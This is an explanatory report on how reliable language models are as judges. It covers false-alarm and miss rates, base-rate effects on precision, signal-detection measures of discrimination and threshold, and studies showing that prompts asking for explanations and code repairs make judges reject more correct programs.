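# Reliability of language models as judges: false alarms, missing abstentions and rewards for finding faults

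## What a model judge does and how its errors are counted

A model judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. The work can be an exam answer, a computer program, a proof, a list of citations or another model's reply to a customer. Companies and researchers use model judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because a simple program cannot grade free text. Judges sometimes report faults in sound work and sometimes pass work that is wrong. Most changes that reduce one kind of error increase the other, so a user can learn little from a single accuracy figure about what a judge will do in practice.

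Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To rank chatbots by how much people liked their answers, they built MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors voted between two anonymous models. GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

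By 2026 model judges were used for much more than ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation, question answering over retrieved documents and compliance checks. Developers also use judges to train other models on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this use. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker over its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabricated citations before review, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for such checkers. Wrong verdicts in a chatbot ranking mostly average out, but in these newer uses a single one can block a code change or lead to an accusation against a named author.

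### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt contains the task, the work to be judged and usually a rubric, which gives the evaluation criteria. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a plain-English requirement for a Python function and an implementation, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models had no tests to go by.

Some prompts include a reference answer, which can greatly reduce a judge's errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers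 in the prompt misled it.

A model judge's simplest output is pass or fail. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges compare answers to trivia questions with accepted answers and reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other judges give a score, often from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Code reviewers commonly return a list of faults. Fact checkers return a verdict on whether a claim is true, and the citation checkers in *HALLMARK* could answer "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". Many setups combine these forms. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked judges of mathematical reasoning for a verdict, the first wrong step, their confidence, an error type and at most forty words of evidence.

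The form of a judge's output limits which errors can be counted. A score of 6 out of 10 counts as finding a fault only if someone has decided that 6 is too low. A choice between two answers shows which one the judge prefers, but both may be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise choices with collecting preferences, and single scores with tasks that need an absolute judgment, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

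A judge that lists faults can also reject a faulty item for the wrong reason. Mazaheri and Mazaheri count a detection whenever the judge calls a faulty solution incorrect, even if it points to the wrong step. Chen and colleagues also checked the stated reasons in an experiment where each faulty recommendation broke exactly one criterion, and found that the right criterion was named in 98% of detections. Detection rates from the two studies may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

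### One convention for two errors

Here "positive" means that the judge reports a fault, and such a report is called a flag. A flag on sound work is a false alarm, and faulty work that the judge passes is a miss.

Papers disagree on which verdict counts as positive. Jin and Chen treat "the code is correct" as the positive verdict, so rejecting correct code is a false negative and accepting buggy code is a false positive. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses the same labels for solutions to reasoning problems. Kim and colleagues reverse them, so a false positive is a real paper that the checker calls hallucinated. Chen and colleagues also count rejection as the positive response. A "high false-negative rate" can therefore describe either a harsh judge or a lax one, depending on the paper.

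The meanings of precision and recall also depend on which verdict is labelled positive. Thakur and colleagues conclude that their weaker judges lack precision rather than recall. "Correct" is the positive verdict in their study, so low precision means that too many of the answers those judges accepted were wrong. This report calls such errors misses. If "incorrect" were the positive verdict, low precision would instead mean that too many of the judges' complaints were baseless.

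### Why a good judge can produce mostly false flags

Four quantities do most of the work:

- The **detection rate** is the share of faulty items that the judge flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound items that it flags.
- The **base rate** is the share of items that are faulty before anyone judges them.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that point to a real fault.

In an invented example, a judge checks 10,000 items with a base rate of 2%, so 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound. Its detection rate is 90%, so it flags 180 of the faulty items and misses 20. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 490 of the sound ones. Only 180 of its 670 flags are correct, a precision of about 27%, even though it judges most items of both kinds correctly.

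Accuracy does not show this. The judge is right on 94.9% of the items, but a program that passed every item would be right on 98% and catch no faults.

In general, with detection rate D, false-alarm rate F and base rate b:

precision = D·b / [D·b + F·(1 − b)]

The same relation is clearer as a ratio of real flags to false ones, which equals (D/F) × b/(1 − b). In the example, D/F is 18 and b/(1 − b) is 1/49, so there are about 0.37 real flags for each false one. The first factor depends on the judge and the second on the share of items that are faulty. If half the items were faulty, the same judge would have a precision of 95%.

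Benchmarks tend to contain many more faults than real work does. Jin and Chen pair each correct program with a buggy one. In *HALLMARK*, 1,490 of the 2,526 references are faulty, whereas Kim and colleagues consider about 2% realistic for a conference. At 2%, they calculate, the best checkers produce one true finding in every 6 to 10 flags, and the most aggressive produce fewer than one in 35. The base rate b changes these absolute figures but leaves the ranking of the checkers essentially unchanged, because b/(1 − b) is the same for all of them.

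Neglecting this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, guards against it by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. At that rate, the judge in the example would have a precision of 61%. Precision falls much further when faults are rarer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 judges that monitor an educational AI product, warns that once real failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them even at a false-alarm rate of only 1%. For example, if 10 of 10,000 items are faulty, a judge that detects 90% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest produces 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones.

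The false-alarm rate is less fixed than such calculations suggest, so a published rate describes only one model with one prompt at one time. Kim and colleagues reworded the prompt for four models and found that the rates changed by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through a hosted service, had a rate of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

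### Separating discrimination from threshold

Suppose a new prompt cuts a judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The judge may have become better at telling sound work from faulty work, or it may just flag less of everything. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a different kind of measure.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception under uncertainty, describes a judge with two numbers. It assumes that the judge sees some amount of apparent evidence of a fault in each item and flags every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty items show more evidence on average than sound ones, but the amounts in each group form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The first number, discrimination (d′), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread. The second, the criterion (c), is the position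 of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

Both follow from the two rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller shares negative ones. For the judge in the example, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ = 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93, and c = −½ (1.282 − 1.645), or about 0.18. In the picture, the sound items centre on 0 and the faulty ones on 2.93. The threshold is at 1.645, slightly above the midpoint of 1.46, so this judge needs a little more evidence to report a fault than a neutral one would.

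The two ways of reaching a false-alarm rate of 1% now come apart. The table applies them to the same 10,000 items.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Misses | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 20 | 27% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Higher threshold only | 73% | 1% | 145 | 98 | 55 | 60% | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Better discrimination only | 97.5% | 1% | 195 | 98 | 5 | 67% | 4.29 | 0.18 |

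The judges passed 55 faulty items in one case and 5 in the other, yet the two improvements look similar from the flags alone, with 98 false flags each and precision between 60% and 70%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore regard a detection rate on known faulty items as the minimum needed to interpret any change in false alarms.

In *HALLMARK*, Claude Opus 4.7 separated valid references from faulty ones better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although it raised more false alarms. Opus detected 90.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid ones, while Gemini detected 47.6% and wrongly flagged 5.0%. The formulas give a d′ of about 2.34 for Opus and 1.58 for Gemini. Gemini's lower false alarm rate comes from its higher threshold, with c at 0.85 compared with −0.15 for Opus.

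If 2% of references are bad, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct and 11% of Opus's. Among 10,000 references, Gemini would miss 105 bad ones and flag about 490 valid ones, while Opus would miss 19 and flag about 1,500. Kim and colleagues argue that the time people have for checking flags usually decides whether a conference can deploy a checker, which favours Gemini's lower false-alarm rate. If a miss does much more harm than a wasted check, Opus is the better choice.

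A high detection rate can also mislead. Among the judges that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested, Ministral-3-14B detected 96.9% of faulty solutions and Qwen3.6-27B detected 90.8%. But Ministral also flagged 69.1% of the correct solutions, compared with 18.5% for Qwen. Its d′, which measures how well a judge separates faulty solutions from correct ones, works out at about 1.4, compared with about 2.2 for Qwen.

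Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of item, also does not show which kind of error a model tends to make. Dong and colleagues describe a related case, in which models decide whether to call a software tool. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it on most examples. They were about equally good at telling the cases apart but needed opposite corrections.

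The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that a model with poor discrimination needs better training or a better design, while one that discriminates well at the wrong threshold only needs the threshold moved. The term "conservative" can also be misleading. Signal detection theory uses it for a high criterion, meaning caution about reporting a signal, so a conservative judge is lenient when the signal is a fault.

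The formulas have two weak points. The first is that z is infinite at 100% and 0%, so they fail when a judge flags all the faulty items or none of the sound ones. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items, for both faulty and sound work. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings, uses this correction. With it, a judge that catches 200 faults out of 200 gets a rate of 200.5/201 and a z of 2.81, while a judge that catches 20 out of 20 gets a z of 1.98. The d′ of a seemingly perfect judge therefore depends partly on the size of the test.

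The other weak point is the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. Cacioli tested it on three small open models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Those models were not judging other people's work, so the result may not carry over exactly. If it did, and faulty items had the wider curve, raising the threshold alone would increase the calculated d′. With one curve about 1.7 times as wide as the other, a ratio within the range Cacioli measured, moving from 5% to 1% false alarms would add about 0.27 to d′ with no real gain in discrimination. A small difference in d′ between judges with very different thresholds is therefore weak evidence that one discriminates better than the other.

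### Verdict inflation

All of these figures compare a verdict with the truth about the work. One can also compare it with the evidence the judge had. Verdict inflation means giving a verdict that is more severe, more generous or more definite than that evidence supports.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri give an example of excess severity. A solution multiplied 5 trees by 6 lemons a year by 10 years and got 300. The judge acknowledged that the result was correct but still flagged the step for a supposed inconsistency in the units. Thakur and colleagues found excess generosity in a trivia test, where GPT-4 Turbo recognised only about a third of the incomplete answers as incorrect. In *HALLMARK*, models with access to bibliographic databases tended to call a reference hallucinated as soon as one database had no record of it. Individual databases routinely lack real papers, so a single failed search supports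 only a verdict of "uncertain".

An inflated verdict can still be right. Some references that a checker fails to find in one search really are fabricated, and a benchmark counts those flags as correct. A judge can also weigh misleading evidence sensibly and reach a wrong verdict. Error rates alone will not reveal inflated verdicts that happen to be right. Finding them requires checking the judge's stated reasons against the work being judged, as Chen and colleagues did when they examined whether each rejection named the criterion that the recommendation had actually violated.

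## Which way judges err: accepting bad work or condemning good work

Most studies that count both kinds of error find that model judges accept too much bad work, but some judges lean towards condemning good work. Part of the disagreement comes from how errors are counted. When most of the work is good, a judge can wrongly condemn more pieces than it wrongly accepts, even if it accepts a larger share of the bad work than it condemns of the good work. Error rates therefore show which way a judge leans more reliably than error counts do.

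### Judges that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the term "agreeableness bias" for a judge's tendency to accept work, including wrong work. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models.

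Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. For example, if 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, a judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would accept about 56 invalid pieces and wrongly flag 37 valid ones. More than 90% of its verdicts would be right, but about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

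Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, and accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. On the same 1,000 items, it would catch 40 bad pieces of feedback instead of 19, but raise 150 false alarms instead of 37. Its d′ is about 1.07, compared with 1.08 for a judge at the two limits. Gemini was stricter than the others but, by that measure, no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

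Giving judges the right answer may not remove the leaning entirely. The 16 small models in *SLMJury* saw a reference answer for every question, yet they tended to judge a strong student model's solutions more accurately than a weaker one's. *SLMJury* attributes this to correct solutions being easier to verify than incorrect ones. The gap was under one percentage point for Qwen3-14B, one of the best judges, and 5 to 8 points for the weakest.

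Judges tend to be even more generous without a reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments. Scores also tend to be generous. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation.

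Language models can mark essays more generously or more harshly than humans do, though essay marking is often cited as another case of generosity. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, with four ways of prompting each version. Human markers had given an average of 66.1 out of 100. Seven of the eight combinations of version and prompt averaged higher, by up to 7.3 points, although one of those differences was not statistically significant. The eighth averaged 3.6 points lower.

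The models also barely separated weak essays from strong ones. Averaged over the models and prompts, their predicted mark was about 66 for an essay that the human marker had given 50 and about 67 for one given 80, so they were generous to weak students and harsh to strong ones. Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because a single person's very low or very high mark is partly chance. But the models' predicted mark rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point from the human.

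The University of Cambridge (2026) reported the same compression in psychology, where AI systems undervalued the best essays and overvalued the worst. The systems also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. The study used 761 essays, so the evidence for compression does not come only from Kay and colleagues' small sample.

### The 2024 leniency model

Thakur and colleagues tried to express a judge's leaning as a single number. Their model assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. In all other cases it fails to apply the criterion and says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. This gives:

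miss rate = (1 − P_c) × P₊

false-alarm rate = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

A judge with no leaning would have a P₊ of 0.5. Thakur and colleagues estimated P₊ for eight judges of trivia answers, and seven were above 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, which implies that it accepted 9% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of right ones. Llama 2 70B, with a P₊ of 0.99, accepted about a third of wrong answers and rejected almost no right ones. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging. Its P₊ was 0.19, so it rejected about 26% of right answers and accepted only 6% of wrong ones.

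P₊ equals the miss rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. A judge's errors raise a system's average score if its share of right answers is below P₊ and lower it if the share is above P₊. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge will on average report a score of 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). The errors cancel when θ is 0.75, which is 0.3 divided by 0.4. On average, a system that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%.

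This also explains an apparent contradiction in Thakur and colleagues' results. Their best judges had a P₊ well above 0.5, yet tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted. A judge with a P₊ of 0.69 does this whenever more than 69% of the answers are right.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its estimates describe judges from 2024 and earlier, and it treats every failure as the same weighted coin toss, so it cannot represent a judge that catches blatant errors but passes subtle ones. Its result for Gemini 2.5 Pro also differs from that of signal detection theory. Using Jain and colleagues' figures, the model gives Gemini a P_c of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge at the two limits, although both have the same d′. So whether Gemini was a better judge or only a stricter one depends partly on which model of judging one accepts.

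### Judges that flag too much

The clearest evidence that judges flag too many errors comes from code comments. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, studied comments that language models wrote in English, Dutch, Chinese, Greek and Polish. Human experts labelled the errors using a list of 26 types. Eight judge models then received the same list, along with the code and the original comment, and had to name the errors and give an overall verdict.

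The judges assigned many labels that the experts did not, especially for missing detail, missing identifiers and comments that stopped too early. Their average precision was close to zero for many error types, though probably in part because some errors were rare. Their overall verdicts were also harsher than the experts'. Judges usually called a comment "incorrect" when the experts had called it partially correct. The experts mostly agreed with a judge's "correct" verdicts, but they often found the comments it called "incorrect" at least acceptable.

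Katzy and colleagues conclude that the judges were too critical in English and more lenient in the other languages. The leniency is less certain, because one model's share of correct comments fell from 81% in English to 11% in Chinese. When fewer comments are correct, a larger share of a judge's favourable verdicts will be wrong even if its threshold stays the same.

A language model judging legal answers was also stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, the judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It rejected answers that human raters considered right in 10.8% of all cases and accepted answers they considered wrong in 0.9%. That is a false-alarm rate of 15% of the right answers and a miss rate of about 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but left out detail.

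*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges' decisions on whether chatbots' answers to difficult questions respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o-mini flagged more violations than the experts did, with 252 false alarms and 112 misses. The other three judges had more misses than false alarms.

But the answers that respected the Declaration outnumbered the violations by about two to one. GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.2% of the sound answers and missed 10.2% of the violations, so its two error rates were almost equal. It was close to neutral, and stood out because the other judges were lenient. The table compares its figures for the more detailed of the two prompts without examples with those of the other judges whose rates are known. A judge with a positive c leans towards passing work.

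| Judge | Work judged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the two limits (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on code | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on code | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Judge in *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | 96.8% | 15.0% | 2.89 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Raad and colleagues) | Human-rights answers | 89.8% | 11.2% | 2.49 | −0.03 |
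| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Raad and colleagues) | Human-rights answers | 82.0% | 8.6% | 2.28 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Raad and colleagues) | Human-rights answers | 79.1% | 6.8% | 2.30 | 0.34 |
| Fanar (Raad and colleagues) | Human-rights answers | 25.7% | 0.9% | 1.72 | 1.51 |

Only the legal judge leans clearly towards flagging, though GPT-4o-mini did so on harder cases. Raad and colleagues also gave the judges 711 answers that the experts had called partially aligned, and made the judges choose between only two verdicts. GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these answers violations, while Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, called only 9% violations.

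### What could explain the difference

Experiments confirm that a judge's threshold depends on the choice of model. Raad and colleagues gave their judges the same prompt, and the three with complete verdicts judged the same answers, yet their thresholds differed. Fanar's figures are less comparable because its safety filter blocked it from judging about a third of the answers, disproportionately the violations.

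Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the thresholds but left the order of the four judges on the borderline answers unchanged. The examples mainly made Fanar stricter. Its detection rate rose from 26% to 45% and its false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 2.7%. Its bias toward accepting answers (c) fell from 1.51 to 1.02, while its ability to tell good answers from bad (d′) rose only from 1.72 to 1.81.

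Models also differ in how much instructions shift their verdicts. In *SLMJury*, a prompt to forgive errors and give partial credit cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it accepted more wrong answers. A prompt to be strict cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it rejected more correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts hardly changed under any of six such prompts. This is limited evidence that its threshold for accepting answers is fixed, since accuracy can stay the same while a judge trades misses for false alarms.

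Whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient depends on more than the model. The only harsh marker in Kay and colleagues' study was GPT-5.1 Instant when given just an essay and the marking criteria, and its average was 3.6 points below the human markers'. When the same model marked the essays one after another in a single chat, with the same criteria, its average was 7.3 points above theirs.

Several experiments have varied the reference answer given to a judge, and they show that its effect depends on the task and on what the judge already knows. In *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. References written by experts largely closed the gap between those questions and the ones the judges couldn't answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had each judge answer the question first and use its own answer as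 the reference. Judges that answered correctly then caught many more wrong answers, but judges that answered incorrectly began to reject correct ones.

Even a correct reference can do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed the same judges different information. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. On news summaries, showing judges the source article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the judges probably treated harmless differences from the reference as faults.

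Judges also do not always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them. When the new reference conflicted with what a judge had learned in training, the judge often failed to apply it and could reject an answer that matched it.

The studies also differ in what they count as a fault, which may explain why some judges look lenient and others strict. Thakur and colleagues counted incomplete trivia answers as wrong, so their judges looked lenient when they accepted them. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge looked strict because it rejected some incomplete legal answers that the human raters accepted. The judges in both studies had reference answers. This explanation fits the results, but neither study graded the same judge's verdicts by both standards.

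Differences between **kinds of task** also fit the pattern, but the evidence is weak. Judges were lenient on code feedback and strict on code comments, but those studies used different models, prompts and standards. *SLMJury* ran the same judges on eight sets of questions, and the best scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Those scores don't show whether the judges' errors were accepting bad answers or condemning good ones. To isolate the effect of the task, an experiment would have to run the same judges with similar prompts on several tasks and report both error rates.

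**Confirming an answer or searching for faults.** Jain and colleagues asked judges whether a piece of feedback was valid, while Katzy and colleagues gave theirs a list of 26 things that might be wrong. The second request seems likely to produce more flags, and one of Katzy and colleagues' experiments supports this. When they split the list into seven groups and asked about each separately, the judges returned about twice as many error labels. The judges found more of the errors that experts had marked, but mainly because they assigned more labels overall. The test is only partial, because the split also gave the judges seven chances to report something instead of one. Similarly, Jin and Chen found that code judges reject more correct programs when asked for explanations and fixes.

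Judges catch obvious errors more reliably. GPT-4 Turbo caught only about a third of the incomplete trivia answers but 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing. Katzy and colleagues' judges did well on comments that contained runnable code or web addresses, which are easy to see, and badly on missing detail. Both comparisons use errors that happened to occur, and the types of error differ in more than visibility. Poor visibility also cannot explain by itself whether judges accept bad work or condemn good work, because judges overlooked missing detail in the trivia answers but reported it too often in the code comments.

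Kumar and colleagues tested visibility more directly by giving or withholding the source material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply passed it all three times. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and pointed to the price range they contained.

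A further experiment varied four inputs separately. Giving the judge the source raised the share of real errors it found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements for the work reduced false alarms the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the user's question reduced neither missed errors nor false alarms.

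## How asking for explanations and fixes produces false faults

Asking a judge to explain its verdict and repair the code generally makes it reject more correct programs. Jin and Chen found large increases in their code-review study. Judging by their figures, the longer request seems mostly to lower the judge's threshold for reporting a fault. The effect is smaller in judges from late 2026, and smaller still when programs that the benchmarks wrongly labelled correct are removed.

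### Verdict, explanation and repair

Jin and Chen took 737 tasks from three public benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python exercises, and QuixBugs contains classic algorithms with known defects. Each task had a correct and a buggy program, so the study could measure both error rates on the same tasks. The five models judged every program with each of three prompts, without running it.

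The verdict-only prompt required only a yes or no. The explanation prompt also required a short reason for the verdict, whether yes or no. The repair prompt required the verdict first and then, only if it was no, an explanation and corrected code.

The choice of prompt affected GPT-4o most. On HumanEval, it rejected 26.2% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, 58.5% with the explanation prompt and 73.2% with the repair prompt. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the repair prompt caught 4 more bugs, which reduced the miss rate from 2.4% to zero, but produced 77 more false alarms.

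The table gives the HumanEval results for all five models. The three figures in each cell are in the same order as the prompts. d′ and c compare the verdict-only prompt with the repair prompt, using the correction for perfect scores described earlier.

| Model | False-alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 2.4 / 0 / 0 | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
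| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 2.4 / 1.2 / 0.6 | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 8.5 / 7.3 / 5.5 | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 6.7 / 14.6 / 4.9 | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 17.1 / 6.7 / 6.1 | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

The threshold for flagging fell for every model, but discrimination changed much less and improved only for Claude. All five models already leaned towards flagging with the verdict-only prompt, unlike most of the judges in the previous section.

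Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. Across the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, it raised false alarms in eight, lowered them in six and left them unchanged in one. Mistral became more lenient on all three benchmarks, and its misses on HumanEval more than doubled. The repair prompt produced more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt in all fifteen.

Several of these models were old when the study appeared in 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had the largest increases, date from 2024.

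### What the judges objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections into twelve categories by the main reason given. Almost half (48.2%) were for an alleged logic error, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Others were for failing to meet a requirement the judge had added (14.1%), for an alleged boundary mistake, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to" (13.2%), or because the judge had misread the requirement (11.7%). Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so most of the complaints were about what the code did.

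A judge can report a false fault by adding a requirement that the task does not contain. Suppose the task is to return every word in a sentence that has more than four letters. Given "green apples and green pears", a correct program returns "green", "apples", "green" and "pears". The judge rejects this output because it contains a duplicate, although the task does not mention duplicates. If the judge then changes the program to remove the second "green", it breaks a program that worked.

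Judges raise the same kind of objection when reviewing hardware designs. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested judges on modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and found that they invented requirements about timing, reset style and coding conventions. Gemma 4 31B rejected one module for lacking a delay stage on its output, but the correct version had no such stage either. The module was faulty for a different reason, so the rejection still counted as a detection.

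### Two prompts without a repair step

An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested two alternative prompts meant to reduce these errors. It used the same benchmarks with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one prompt, the judge had to list everything the code was required to do, mark each item as satisfied or not, and then give a verdict. With the other, it had to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code actually did, and compare the two point by point.

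Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the verdict-only prompt led to false alarms on 34% of correct programs. Listing obligations reduced this to 29%, and comparing behaviour reduced it to 23%. GPT-4o improved most on HumanEval, from 47.6% to 28.0% with the list and 14.6% with the comparison. But on MBPP, the list raised GPT-4o's false alarms from 36.3% to 51.7%, and the comparison raised Gemini's from 33.5% to 37.5%.

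These gains are hard to interpret because the study tested only correct programs. The alternative prompts may just have raised the judges' thresholds.

The rejection rates also differed between the two studies. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the later one. With the repair prompt, it rejected 89.0% and 73.2%, respectively. The direction of the effect therefore seems more dependable than its size.

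### Newer models and corrected labels

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag reused the original study's programs and prompts and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks.

Under the original scoring method, the new judges rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct when given the verdict-only prompt and 20.3% when given the repair prompt. The original five models averaged 41.9% and 60.7%. The new judges' rejection rate therefore rose by 5.4 percentage points instead of 18.8, but by a similar factor (1.37 compared with 1.45). Farrag changed the models, the sampling settings and the system prompt together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models.

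Some of the labels were also wrong. The MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The benchmark therefore counts a correct rejection of this program as a false alarm.

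Farrag first removed programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests. On the rest, false alarms rose from 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt to 14.0% with the explanation prompt and 16.0% with the repair prompt. All six models rejected more correct programs when asked for a repair, with increases of 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

Further checks found that 79 of the remaining "correct" programs, many of them Java versions, failed on valid inputs. After removing these and restoring some wrongly excluded programs, the false-alarm rate rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that judges had rejected. Some programs failed only at numeric limits, such as integers too large for the language to store. If those programs are counted as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

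The corrections also affect the classification of the 4,190 false rejections. Farrag's most systematic check confirmed defects in 39 more programs, and in 29 of them, a judge that rejected the program had identified the defect. So some of the logic errors that the original study called "unsupported" were probably real, though nobody has recounted them.

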